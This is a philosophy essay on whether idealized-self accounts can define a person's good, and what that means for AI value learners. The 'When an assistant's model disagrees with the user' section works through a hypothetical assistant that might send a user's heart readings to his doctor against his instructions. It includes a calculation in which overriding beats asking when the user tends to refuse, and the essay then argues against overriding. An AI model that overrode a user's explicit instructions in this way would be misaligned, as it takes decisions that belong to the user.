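An assistant that waits a few weeks and asks Miriam about the convent again assumes that her later answer will be better. She may be calmer by then, or she may just have forgotten what moved her. Anyone who writes down an idealization procedure has to make many such assumptions about which changes improve a person's judgment and which merely alter it. The bootstrapping objection is that nobody can justify these assumptions without already having a view about what is good for people, the view the procedure was supposed to supply.

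If a definition of "fully informed and rational" uses no evaluative terms, a person could meet its conditions and end up with desires that nobody would consider better than their original ones. If the definition requires the person to reflect well, it relies on a standard of good reflection that may itself depend on what is good for the person. Subjectivists face this problem even if they can answer Enoch's question of why they should idealize at all.

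### Definitions that leave values out

Brandt tried hardest to keep values out of the idealization. He calls cognitive psychotherapy "value-free reflection" in a passage that Velleman quotes, and the therapy's instructions do not require anyone to judge whether the facts change the patient's desires for the better.

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), objected to such definitions with cases in which vivid knowledge disables a person. In a case of the kind he had in mind, a man enjoys having dinner with his friends. He knows roughly how digestion works, but if he pictured it repeatedly and in detail, he would be too disgusted to eat in company. His desire would not survive Brandt's test, so it is irrational by Brandt's definition. Most of us would conclude instead that he should avoid picturing digestion at dinner.

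Brandt could reply that the disgust would wear off, as it does for many medical students. That may be true of most people. But if it never wore off for this man, Brandt would have to call his desire for company at dinner irrational, although the man has no false beliefs and has made no logical error.

Railton has a better reply. His account appeals to what the disgusted man would want for his actual self, who is not picturing anything. He might well want his actual self to go to dinner and enjoy it. The reply works only if his disgust does not affect what he wants for his actual self, and Shemmer points out that nothing in Railton's definition guarantees this. An advisor who is rational only about means will pursue his own goals, whatever they are. If he wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, Shemmer thinks we should conclude that he has a perverse desire to see his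 actual self suffer, not that hard work is good for his actual self. Similarly, the disgusted man might also be revolted by the thought of his actual self eating in company.

Shemmer infers that the advisor needs a standard for getting from what he wants for himself to what he should want for someone in a different position. Suppose the advisor has learned to love expensive wine, and knows that his actual self would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. It seems obvious that he should not recommend the wine. But a rule telling him to recommend what he wants for himself, except whatever his actual self would not enjoy, relies on ideas of pleasure and well-being that the account was meant to explain. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent instead would make the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means aiming at their well-being.

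Loeb finds a similar trade-off in Railton's account. He thinks the account does more than Brandt's to explain why informed desires are better than uninformed ones, but the idealization it needs to do this undermines Railton's own requirement that a person's good be able to engage them.

### Definitions that require good reflection

Even accounts meant to avoid evaluative terms often include a word that sounds evaluative. Sidgwick's chooser realizes the consequences "adequately", Brandt's patient pictures the facts at an appropriate time, and Harsanyi's agent is in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

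A definition of a person's good can use standards of good reasoning without being circular, provided those standards do not themselves depend on what is good for her. We can say that someone has ignored evidence or contradicted herself without knowing anything about her welfare. Such standards are enough to handle the case of the man with the petrol, who would change his mind if he had better evidence.

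Rules of logic and evidence are not enough to exclude the disgust of the man at dinner. We would also have to say that his disgust is out of proportion, or that it would make him lose his friends and he is better off with them. These are judgments about how he should feel or what is good for him.

Shemmer tries to constrain the advisor without mentioning welfare. He requires that the advice be reasonable and that the advisor be able, at least in principle, to justify it to someone whom the actual self has good reason to trust. Suppose a man's fully informed self converts to a religion and wants his actual self to convert too, though the information permits conversion without requiring it. On the reading of Railton that Shemmer finds most successful, the informed self could not justifiably want this if converting would be unreasonable for the actual man. The constraint avoids circularity about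 well-being, but it still needs a standard of what is reasonable. Shemmer also thinks the resulting notion of a person's good falls short of the ordinary one.

### Letting the actual person choose the conditions

Another way to avoid importing somebody else's values is to use the actual person's own standards of good judgment. Connie Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) suggests how this might work. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, sets out Rosati's view, which Rosati calls two-tier internalism, as two requirements. Suppose a certain choice is the best one for Martha:

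1. Under ideal conditions for judging her own good, if Martha considered her actual situation as someone about to enter it, she would want her actual self to make that choice.
2. Under ordinary optimal conditions, Martha cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions.

Ordinary optimal conditions are those in which most people make most of their judgments. They exclude states such as sleep, drunkenness, delusion, clinical depression and intense emotion. Under these conditions, Martha may not be able to see that the choice is good for her. But she would have some motivation to make it if she learned that her ideally placed self would want it for her.

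Rosati proposed this only as a test that any theory of a person's good must pass. Defenders of idealization could also use it to define the ideal conditions, by saying that the right conditions for Martha are the ones she accepts when sober, awake and reasonably calm.

They would then have to say what makes conditions "ordinary optimal". If these are the conditions most people are in most of the time, the definition assumes no values, but it might include being tired, worried about money and short of time. If they are conditions that do not distort judgment, we need to know what counts as distortion. Drunkenness is easy to exclude, but depression is harder, as Hawkins's example of Martha shows. Martha is an artist who rightly suspects that her recurrent depressions improve her work. Medication would end them and give her a better life overall, but her art would suffer. She might think that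 she sees something true when depressed and loses sight of it when well.

We could ask Martha whether to exclude depression, but we would have to decide whether to ask her when she is well or depressed. If we use further conditions to decide that, someone can ask who chose those conditions, which starts a regress. In practice the regress can stop early, because hardly anyone, including people who have experienced both, thinks their judgment is best when they are drunk or delusional. We could reasonably start by excluding a short list of conditions that nearly everyone rejects. That list will not settle disputes about grief, religious ecstasy or falling in love, which some people regard as distortions and others as the times when they see most clearly.

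Hawkins's own objection is that people disagree about the ideal conditions even when they are calm and sober. She describes another woman, Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Maud and Martha may accept different conditions as authoritative, and neither set need reliably reveal what is good for a person. Rosati's two requirements call for a single set of conditions that everyone accepts as authoritative and that reliably reveals what is good for each person, and Hawkins doubts that there is one. She adds that many people trust judgments they made with little information or by poor reasoning, and that it would be hard to persuade all of them not to.

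A defender could stop looking for one set of conditions that fits everyone, and say that each person's good depends on the conditions she herself accepts. Hawkins's objection has much less force against this version. But suppose Maud accepts only conclusions that she reaches after long fasting and prayer, and these always confirm that she should avoid pleasure. The defender must then either say that her miserable life is good for her or find a fault in her standards that she would not admit.

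Hawkins would drop the idealized conditions. She thinks a person's good must be connected to her psychology at the time she has it, not before. If something is intrinsically good for a person now and she is aware of it, she must respond to it positively or have a lasting positive attitude to it, such as valuing it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known. Hawkins's example is Samia, who writes for a newspaper. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems to her to have no value apart from the wages, so it is very hard to believe that it is intrinsically good for her. Maud, on the other hand, might respond well to a life with more pleasure if she came to live it, even though nothing she could learn about that life attracts her now.

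This avoids the question of how to idealize Maud, but Hawkins offers it only as a necessary condition. Maud might respond well to many different lives once she was living them, and the condition does not rank those lives.

### Standards that endorse themselves

Perhaps a person could use her own standards to correct them. Maud could use her present standard to choose which standard to use, adopt that one, and repeat this until she chooses the standard she already has.

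Suppose Miriam might use any of three standards for deciding which of her judgments to trust:

- Standard $a$ is to trust what survives argument and evidence.
- Standard $b$ is to trust what still seems right after long prayer.
- Standard $c$ is to use the method of the person she most admires, who happens to be a judge who relies on argument.

Let $f(s)$ be the standard that $s$ endorses. When Miriam argues about whether to rely on argument, the case for it survives. When she prays about whether to rely on prayer, it seems right. So

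$$f(a) = a, \qquad f(b) = b, \qquad f(c) = a$$

Both $a$ and $b$ endorse themselves, so Miriam cannot use self-endorsement to choose between them. If she starts with $c$, she moves to $a$ and stays there. She might take this as support for $a$, since she reached it by reflection and it endorses the steps she took. But if she had most admired her aunt, a nun who relies on prayer, $c$ would have led her to $b$, and $b$ would have endorsed those steps just as firmly.

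If argument and prayer instead each recommended the other, Miriam would go back and forth between them forever. Three standards that each recommend exactly one standard can be arranged in $3^3 = 27$ ways. In 8 of these no standard recommends itself, in 12 exactly one does, and in 7 two or three do. Every starting point leads to the same standard in only 9 of the 27. Real standards are not random, so these figures don't estimate how often people would converge. But they show that convergence depends on what the standards happen to recommend, so we can't assume it just because each step of the reflection follows the person's own rules.

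### Reflective equilibrium

People learned most of what they know about how to think by using the abilities they were testing. We check one memory against others, and we use our reasoning when rested to discover that we reason badly when tired. Nobody can suspend all their standards at once and choose new ones without relying on any. Defenders of reflective equilibrium, the method of mutual adjustment that Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice*, accept this and see the circularity in Miriam's reflection as a normal part of all thinking.

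They can also explain why some standards deserve more trust than others. Suppose Miriam looks back and finds that she regrets the decisions she argued through most carefully. That would be evidence against relying on argument, and by the standards of argument she should take it seriously. A standard that could have failed its own test gains some support by passing. But if her rule is to trust whatever her spiritual director tells her, including what he says about whether to trust him, the rule can't fail as long as he tells her to trust him, so passing gives it no support.

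Critics can reply that this works in science because the world can contradict a theory. If a theory predicts an eclipse on Tuesday and there is none, people who disagree about almost everything else can see that the prediction failed. On a full-information account, no separate fact about Miriam's good could contradict her standard in this way. Even regret counts against a standard only if she accepts regret as evidence. Railton's traveller Lonnie learned to want clear fluids because they made him feel better, but if Maud felt better after a pleasant afternoon, she might take that as a sign of the devil's influence.

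Whether the circle is a problem depends on what the equilibrium is used for. If Miriam's good does not depend on her standards, reflecting with them is a fallible way to learn about it, and the circle is no worse than the one involved in checking memories against other memories. The circle is also harmless if she only wants to decide what to do, since she has to decide somehow. It is vicious if someone says that $a$'s recommendations are good for her *because* $a$ endorses itself, since $b$ also endorses itself.

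A defender of idealization can still say that Miriam's starting point breaks the tie, because it is her good and whom she admires is part of who she is. Two women who differ in this way might really have different goods. This answer is reasonable for Miriam, but much less attractive for the girl whose parents refused to send her to school, if they also taught her that her father is the best judge of every question, including how far she should trust herself. If she reflects by that standard, she will only arrive back at it. To say that her upbringing gave her a bad starting point, we need a standard that she does not have.

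### Inferring people's standards from what they do

A value learner could try to learn what a person wants and also the person's standards for improving their own judgment. People's behavior provides plenty of evidence of these standards. Suppose Miriam sleeps on large decisions, asks her sister for advice about money but not about men, and disowns things she said in anger. A learner might infer that she trusts her calm judgments more than her angry ones, and give more weight to what she says when she is calm.

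But this evidence comes from the same unidealized person. Miriam may feel calm when she is avoiding a painful subject, and she may admit that she resents her family only when she is angry. She may also call her judgment clear whenever it favours what she already wants. In that case, the learner has mistaken one of her desires for a standard for correcting them. To find the error, it would need another standard for deciding which of her views about good judgment to believe.

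*Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is a plan for combining a person's many conflicting preferences into a single utility function. Meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, are central to it. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes has one, and so does someone who wants her values to be consistent. Armstrong starts with partial preferences, the limited comparisons that people make within their own mental models of a situation. He then weights these and adjusts the weights according to the person's meta-preferences.

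Suppose a learner gives Miriam's desire for politics a weight of 6 and her desire for the convent a weight of 5. Much of her interest in politics comes from a desire to be admired, and she has a meta-preference against acting on that desire. If this meta-preference halves the weight of politics to 3, the convent is ahead. Now suppose the learner discovers that Miriam considers the meta-preference a relic of her strict schooling and wants it to have only a fifth of its effect. The reduction falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, so politics has a weight of 5.4 and is ahead again. She might also have a preference about how much this last preference should count. Her preferences do not determine the level at which the learner should stop, unless she has a preference about that too.

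Armstrong aims for a utility function that is adequate rather than perfect, and accepts that its designers must put some assumptions in. He and Sören Mindermann had also proved a theorem about the limits of inferring an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour. He relies on brief hypothetical questions that a person could answer more or less as they are, instead of simulating years of reflection, which keeps the results closer to the actual person. The bootstrapping objection remains, because someone still has to choose the questions and the rule for combining the answers, but these assumptions are easier to find and dispute than those in a phrase like "fully rational".

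An idealization that assumes some values may be enough for a learner that only has to avoid serious mistakes. Its designers might assume that people judge badly when they are drunk or have been deceived, and that people should be able to reverse decisions they regret. These assumptions rely on values, but nearly everyone who uses the system would accept them. Philosophers who want to define a person's good cannot rely on such assumptions as easily, because their definition would then depend partly on what most people already think is good.

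A learner could go further in small steps, making only the improvements that the person's present standard approves and then asking the improved person to approve the next one. The obvious early steps, such as correcting false beliefs, are probably safe, but a series of approved steps can lead to a result that the original standard would reject. Suppose that each of Maud's standards would approve a successor that allows one more hour of pleasure a week. After twenty steps she would allow herself twenty hours, which her original standard would have condemned. If each standard would also approve a successor that requires one more hour of fasting, the learner could use the same rule to lead her in the opposite direction, and whoever chose which steps to offer her would determine where she ended up. The learner could prevent this by requiring her original standard to approve every later one,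 but then Maud would probably never allow herself much more pleasure than she does now.

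## Whether the idealized self's advice has authority over the actual person

Suppose designers found an idealization procedure that nobody objected to, and it turned Maud into a woman who enjoyed most of her days and wanted her actual self to enjoy hers. Maud could accept each step of the procedure and still ask why she should care what this woman wants for her. Maud believes that pleasure comes from the devil, and the woman no longer does, so Maud might listen to her much as she would listen to any stranger who had lost her faith.

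People trust their desires most when they know what their options are like, according to a suggestion by David Lewis that Sobel reports. They generally let desire decide matters of mere taste, such as which ice cream to buy, where they usually know the options well. If knowledge gives desires authority, the desires of someone who knew everything should have a great deal of it, which is a reason to listen to the idealized self. But an idealized self differs from the actual person in more than knowledge, since it has no use for some things the actual person needs and may care about different things.

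### How becoming informed can spoil the test

Lonnie's idealized self did not need the information that Lonnie lacked. In a similar case from Muehlhauser and Williamson, someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and so has no desire to look it up.

It would be a mistake to identify a person's good with what her informed self wants for herself. Shope (1978) called this mistake the conditional fallacy, and thought it also affected Rawls's definition of a person's good. The fallacy is to define a thing by what would happen under a certain condition while overlooking that the condition could change the thing itself. An example would be defining a dark room as one that would look dark to anyone who inspected it with a lamp. *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* (Hyun 2015) quotes a broader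 definition from Robert Johnson (1999), which covers any overlooked dependence between the thing defined and either half of the conditional.

Railton considers what the idealized self would want if it were in the actual person's place. This deals with the film case, because the informed self knows that someone who wants to see the film and doesn't know the times should look them up. It also helps with Shemmer's case of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs for a difficult problem. The informed self can want the problem for himself without wanting it for the labourer, who could make nothing of it.

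*Ideal Agent Theories* (2004), a blog post on how to read Railton, suggests imagining that the actual person gains full powers for a frozen moment, decides, and then returns to his ordinary state. It warns against picturing the advisor as a second person who goes on existing after the decision. On this reading, the advisor has a stake in the advice because he will have to live with it.

Imagining a return to the actual person's position can also distort the advisor's judgment. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a man whose strongest desire is that his mind should never decline, and who would rather die than become less intelligent than he has been. Full information need not change this desire, so his advisor may share it. But for the advisor, being in the man's position would mean a catastrophic loss of intelligence, and in that position he would want to die. This is no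 reason to think that death would be good for the man, who has not lost any intelligence himself.

One repair is to hold fixed what the man's desire is about, so that the advisor wants only to be no stupider than the man is now. The post favors changing the question instead. The advisor should suppose that he is, and always has been, in the man's position, and ask what to want in that case. He may use everything he knows about the world, but he must ignore the fact that he knows it. For example, if he finds a subject fascinating, he can reason that someone who had never heard of it should take a course in it. This seems to work for the film and for the man who fears decline, and Railton could adopt it with little change to his account.

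The fallacy returns if the advisor has to talk to the person. On Kate Manne's view, which Hyun criticizes, a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal advisor who reasoned with them would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. A man about to drink petrol has a reason to find out what is in his glass, but once the advisor has told him, he has no motive to find out. Manne answers that a shorter conversation would do, in which the advisor says only that the drink is not what he thinks. Hyun accepts this but describes a lonely woman whom even the shortest conversation exhausts for weeks. She has an excellent reason to ring an old friend who is in town, but she would no longer want to after any talk with an advisor.

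Hyun's case is about reasons, and few people are so easily exhausted. But an assistant that learns about its users by chatting with them could make the same mistake. An hour's conversation might relieve a user's loneliness for the evening and lead the assistant to conclude that she does not much want to see her friends.

### An advisor who thinks the life not worth living

A more disturbing objection in Sobel's 1994 paper, as Muehlhauser and Williamson explain it, is that an advisor used to a far better existence might decide that the actual self is so limited as to be better off dead. We might think the same of ourselves if we imagined surviving an accident with severe brain damage, because we would compare that life with the one we had lost. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes better for a person than going on living, but he worries that this advisor would recommend it even to someone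 whose life is good in itself, because that life falls so far short of the advisor's own.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggests that the objection rests on how people judge gains and losses. People judge outcomes relative to their current situation, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose that an hour of Walter's life is worth 30, an hour of his advisor's life 100, and an hour of being dead 0. If losses count double, the advisor values becoming Walter at −140 an hour, twice the fall of 70. But he values being dead at −200, twice the fall of 100, so he should still prefer to be Walter. He prefers death only if he treats it as an escape from the comparison and scores it at 0, while still measuring Walter's life from 100. People may well think this way about dementia,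 but it means measuring the two options from different starting points.

Yudkowsky argues that an idealization would have to remove such judgments anyway. Experimenters can use them to lead people into circular preferences, so a procedure that gives consistent advice must score outcomes themselves instead of gains and losses. The advisor would then value Walter's life at 30 and know that Walter would experience small improvements as large gains. This is a good reply because there is a reason to remove these judgments apart from answering Sobel. But it requires someone to decide that caring about gains and losses is always an error, and some people care for its own sake that their lives get better rather than worse.

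A defender of Railton might say instead that the advisor must judge as if he were about to become Walter again. That could make matters worse, since people may feel a loss most keenly when it is about to happen. A musician who is about to go deaf may dread deafness far more than she will mind it ten years later. It is better for the advisor to suppose that he has always been Walter, because then he has no loss to mourn. He might still think an afternoon of playing patience worthless, though this is unlikely, because he knows exactly how much Walter enjoys the game and started out with Walter's desires. If he did, Railton's account would have no independent standard by which to call his judgment snobbish.

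One reader of the essay thinks the obvious advice would be to raise Walter to the advisor's level, since whoever created the advisor must already know how. But a computer that can model a wiser Walter may be unable to make the actual Walter wiser, and Railton's advisor is only hypothetical, so no one created it.

### Advice that leaves a person cold

An advisor who respects the actual person's life may still want things for it that mean nothing to that person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based accounts to the intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to their own ends. Rosati (1995) argues that full-information accounts can violate this requirement.

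In an example Norlin gives in reviewing her paper, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy that the woman lacks to grasp how this hurts them, and with it the advisor may want her to stop. The woman may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate would be by an imaginary self obsessed with it. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted.

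It might help if the advisor explained its advice. If it pointed out that the woman's friends no longer ring her, and she would like them to, she would have a reason she could recognize. But sometimes the advisor may have no such reason to offer. In the comments on *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, the post's author imagines that learning all the facts about snails would, for no intelligible reason, make people want to count blades of grass. He thinks this would expose a fault in our psychology and would give nobody a reason to count grass. A commenter replies that a full-information theorist could accept that counting grass would then be good for us, and add that we have little reason to think we are like that. The informed self might also notice the desire's odd origin and want to be rid of it. These are reasons to expect few such cases, but they don't explain why the desire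 would have authority if it survived.

Shemmer describes a gay man whose informed self tries a relationship with a woman, comes to prefer it, and is disgusted by his former desires. The informed self wants the actual man to start changing, and tells him that the delight he would gain is one he has felt before, in other circumstances, and would like to feel again. The actual man cannot check this. Shemmer says that an advisor must be able to justify the advice, and that without a justification it "becomes an imposition".

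Shemmer, however, counts very little advice as justified. Suppose you have only eaten chocolate ice cream, and your informed self has tried vanilla and likes it better. Shemmer thinks your informed self cannot justify wanting you to want vanilla, because tasting it merely caused the preference and the preference serves no aim you already have. That seems too strict, since people take such advice from friends with similar tastes and soon find out whether it was good. The gay man has much better grounds for refusing, because his advisor despises something central to his life and asks him to give it up before he can test the promise.

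Rosati is unsure how much her objection proves. She allows, in a passage Shemmer quotes, that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided its standpoint "speaks to those concerns that led us to seek" a wider view. She also worries that full information could give the advisor character traits that the actual person finds repugnant. Rosati argues separately that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by treating the ideals as part of her motives. This would help the tactless woman if she wished she were kinder, because the advice would then reflect one of her own motives.

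If she has no such wish, a defender has to choose between two requirements. The stronger, that the advice move her once she understands it, would limit her good to what she can already come to care about. The weaker, two-tier internalism, is only that in ordinary good conditions she care about what she would want under ideal ones. But someone who distrusts her idealized self may not care about that either, and it is hard to believe that nothing is good for her as a result.

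### Wanting things for other people

Even advice that a person finds compelling may have nothing to do with her own good. Suppose Grace is considering giving a kidney to a stranger. Her informed self knows how painful and risky the operation is, and wants her to go ahead for the stranger's sake. If whatever her informed self wants her to seek is good for her, then donating the kidney is no sacrifice.

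*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) sets out the general argument. A voluntary act is what the person most wants to do, and if it is also informed, standard desire theories imply that it is in the person's best interest. Nobody could then knowingly and willingly give up their own good for someone else, yet people plainly sometimes do. The argument applies to unrestricted theories, which count all of a person's desires. Rosati says that ideal-advisor accounts need refining for a similar reason, since not everything a person might want herself to want if fully informed is part of her good. Sobel notes that Mill already allowed for this, and that it has proved hard to say which desires are connected with a person's good.

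Leaving out all desires about other people would exclude too much. Grace wants her husband to be happy with her, which surely bears on how her life goes. Sidgwick's condition that the person has only her own existence to consider has the same fault if we take it literally. A more promising idea is to count only what the advisor wants for Grace's own sake. The advisor may want for Grace's own sake that she keep her kidney, and want for the stranger's sake that she give it away. Only the first desire would bear on Grace's good. But if "for Grace's own sake" just means "for Grace's good", the account is circular.

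### Darwall's rational care

Stephen Darwall's book *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002) explains what is good for a person in terms of caring about that person. On his theory, which Dye quotes in a review of the same title, a thing is good for a person if it is "something one should desire for him for his sake", insofar as one cares for him. The person's own desires, informed or not, do not settle what is good for them. Someone who cares about Grace can wish for her sake that she would keep her kidney, and still admire her for giving it away.

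Darwall's theory also helps with people who care too little about themselves. A man who thinks he deserves to suffer may have an idealized self who agrees with him. Darwall would instead ask what someone who cared about the man should want for him, which is unlikely to be more suffering. In a passage Dye quotes, Darwall says that welfare involves an agent-neutral norm, which differs from the norm of a person's own rational preference. The agent-neutral norm applies to those who care about the man whether or not he cares about himself.

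Shemmer's complaint about benevolent advisors might also apply to Darwall, because caring about someone looks like wanting what is good for them. Darwall can avoid this circularity if we can recognize caring without using the idea of welfare. That is plausible, since a small child may be upset by a friend's tears and try to comfort her before having any idea of what makes a life go well. The word "should" raises a larger difficulty. Two people who love Grace may want very different things for her, and a theory of her good needs to determine which of them is right. A parent might also want a child to be honest for the child's own sake, even when honesty will harm the child more than it helps.

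For a value learner, the theory loses much of the appeal of full-information accounts, because no prediction of Grace's informed desires would settle what a caring person should want for her. Facts about her psychology are still evidence. Caring about Grace also doesn't give anyone the right to run her life. Many people who act paternalistically, interfering with others for their own good, care about them very much.

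### When an assistant's model disagrees with the user

Suppose Walter, like the elderly person in Railton's 2020 interview, wants to keep a medical problem private. His watch has recorded an irregular heartbeat all week. His AI assistant fills in a monthly questionnaire for his doctor, and Walter tells it to report that his heart is fine. The assistant estimates an 80 per cent chance that a fully informed Walter would want the doctor to know.

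Suppose this prediction is correct, and informed Walter wants the doctor to be told for his own sake. On a full-information account, telling the doctor would then be good for Walter, but that would not settle whether the assistant may do it. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help a competent patient still needs the patient's consent.

The assistant could start by telling Walter that an irregular heartbeat can be harmless or can lead to a stroke, and that doctors can often treat it. This requires accurate information he can use, but no theory about his idealized self. Informing him can still be manipulative, because an assistant steering him toward a particular answer could describe strokes in great detail and leave out the side effects of the drugs.

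The assistant could also ask Walter why he wants to hide the readings. He might say that he does not mind the pills but is afraid that the doctor will make him give up his flat. This may be new to the assistant, and it could change its estimate of what an informed Walter would want. The assistant could then offer to help him ask the doctor about treatment and about living alone. Asking him a tenth time after he has answered would be pressure, even if the assistant asked politely.

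If Walter still insists, the assistant could decline to enter a false reading. The doctor relies on the questionnaire, so the assistant can justify declining without any claim about Walter's good. Walter can still fill it in himself. Declining becomes coercive if the assistant uses it to pressure him, for example by refusing to order his groceries until he sees the doctor.

Overriding him would mean sending the readings against his instructions. A calculation about his good might support this. Suppose that telling the doctor is worth 10 to Walter if his informed self would want it and −20 if not, perhaps because he would lose his flat for nothing. With 80 per cent confidence, the expected value of overriding him is

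$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$$

Suppose instead that the assistant informs Walter and asks him, and that he agrees in 60 per cent of the cases where his informed self would want the doctor to know, and in none of the others. The expected value of asking is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 4.8$, so asking is better than overriding him. If he would agree in only 40 per cent of those cases, the value falls to 3.2 and overriding him is better. On this calculation, Walter's readiness to say no is a reason to stop asking him.

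The calculation also leaves out some risks. If Walter discovers what the assistant did, he may take off the watch, and then nobody will know when his heart gets worse. The assistant may also be overconfident, since Walter knows things about his own life that it has never recorded. These are good reasons for caution, but a more accurate assistant could overcome them. The remaining objection is that decisions about his own body and medical records belong to Walter, even when he makes them badly. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude similarly tells Claude to weigh a user's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to favour autonomy, when a legal activity endangers only that user.

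That presumption no longer holds if Walter collapses or is too confused to understand the question. The assistant should then call for help, because he is no longer making a decision that it could respect. While he is well, it could ask him whom to call and what to tell them. The 80 per cent estimate might help it decide when to raise the subject.

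## Whether an idealized self can be inferred from actual choices

Walter's assistant estimated an 80 per cent chance that an informed Walter would want his doctor to know. It had to infer this from the actual Walter's choices, all of which reflected what he believed and cared about at the time. To work out what his idealized self would want, a value learner must correct for his false beliefs and his errors of reasoning, and predict how his intrinsic desires would change if he knew more. It can do well at one of these tasks and fail at another, and a mistake in any of them can reverse its advice.

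### Three corrections to one choice

Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take a sleeping pill. The sleep is worth 10 to her, on a scale where leaving the pill in its box is worth 0. The pill may make her dependent, which would cost her $d$, and the true probability of this is 0.4. Ana believes that the probability is $q$. She may also discount the cost because it lies months away, so let $w$ be the weight she gives it, where 1 is full weight. The pill's expected value to her is then

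$$V = 10 - w\,q\,d$$

Suppose for now that she gives the cost its full weight. The table shows three combinations of belief and cost that would each lead her to take the pill.

| Ana's belief $q$ | Cost of dependence $d$ | Value she expects | Value at the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 8 | −6 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Ana's choice to take the pill can support opposite advice, depending on her beliefs and preferences. If she thinks the risk of dependence is 0.05 and would hate being dependent, she is making a mistake, and a learner should advise her against the pill. If she thinks the risk is 0.4 and would not mind dependence much, she already has the facts and the pill is good for her.

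Watching Ana make this choice many times would not help much. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta$ set to 1, she would leave the pill in its box about once in 3,000 nights if she expected 8, and about once in 400 if she expected 6. A learner could detect this difference with enough observations, but an Ana who expected 8 and had a $\beta$ of 0.75 would behave just like the Ana who expected 6. The Anas in the top and bottom rows of the table both expect 8, so they would behave identically at any given level of noise. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies a model of this kind to the decisions of language models, reports the same difficulty. Choices under uncertainty can reveal the expected utility quite precisely and still give little information about the beliefs and utilities that the model multiplies to get it. The paper reports this about its own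 estimates and does not claim to prove that no such data could separate beliefs from utilities.

Errors of reasoning can have the same effect. Suppose Ana knows that the probability of dependence is 0.4 and that its harm to her would be 40, but late at night she gives that harm only half its weight. She expects $10 - 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 40 = 2$ and takes the pill. The corrected value is −6 if the discount is an error, but it may still be 2 if she really cares less about what happens to her next year. Rawls would call the discount irrational, but Railton, who requires the idealized self to be rational only about means, might not. A learner could measure the discount exactly without finding out which of them is right.

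The standard choice model can't identify errors either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, explains that the two fields reached the same formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that a person's choices look random because the observer can't see everything that affects the person's preferences at that moment. If Ana leaves the pill in its box one night, they would assume she had a reason we don't know about. Machine-learning researchers often treat the randomness as noise, in which case she may have made a mistake. The formula gives her choice the same probability under both interpretations.

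Ana's desires could also change. People sometimes get used to conditions they dreaded, and after a year of dependence Ana might rate its badness at 15 instead of 40. At the true probability, the value of the pill would then be $10 - 0.4 \times 15 = 4$, so the pill would be good for her, although its value was $-6$ when only her belief was corrected. Ana has never been dependent, so her own choices provide little evidence of how bad she would find dependence after living with it. A learner would have to study people who have been dependent and assume that she is like them.

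Even a perfect prediction would not determine whether to use the 40 or the 15. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), a paper in economic theory, suggests judging a person's welfare by their earlier preferences if temptation changed those preferences, and by their later ones if new circumstances did, such as illness or parenthood. This seems sensible, but dependence on a drug fits both descriptions. Ana may have learned that dependence is easier to live with than she feared, or the drug may have made her stop caring about something that matters.

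### What unlimited data would leave open

These difficulties might seem to come from having too little data. In an essay on the Arbital website, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano considers a plan for AI in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better by those preferences. He likes the fact that researchers can start building such systems now. But he thinks the plan faces a problem even in an "easy" version, which gives the learner unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. As Christiano describes it, the difficulty comes from trying to find a better policy than the one the learner is learning from. (A policy is a complete description of what someone would do in every situation.)

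Access to Ana's whole policy would certainly help the learner. It could look up what she would do after reading an accurate leaflet about the pill, which might be all it needs to correct her belief. But it could also look up what she would do after a frightening film about addiction, or after a year of dependence, and it would still have to determine which of these situations shows what is good for her. If the learner is meant to improve on Ana's choices rather than just imitate them, it can't skip this step, because it has to identify which of her choices are mistakes.

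Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the problem exact. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. If the person's policy is $\pi$, a pair fits their behaviour when

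$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly and so would learn nothing from further observation. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. All the pairs in this table fit Ana's behaviour equally well.

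| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good sleep without dependence ($R$) | Fairly sensibly, with some biases ($p$) |
| Nothing; every outcome has a reward of 0 | By a fixed policy that ignores rewards |
| To do exactly what she does; each such act has a reward of 1 and any other act 0 | By always taking the act with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to do what she does; each such act has a reward of −1 and any other act 0 | By always taking the act with the lowest immediate reward |
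| The opposite of what she seems to want ($-R$) | By treating every reward as if it were its negative ($-p$) |

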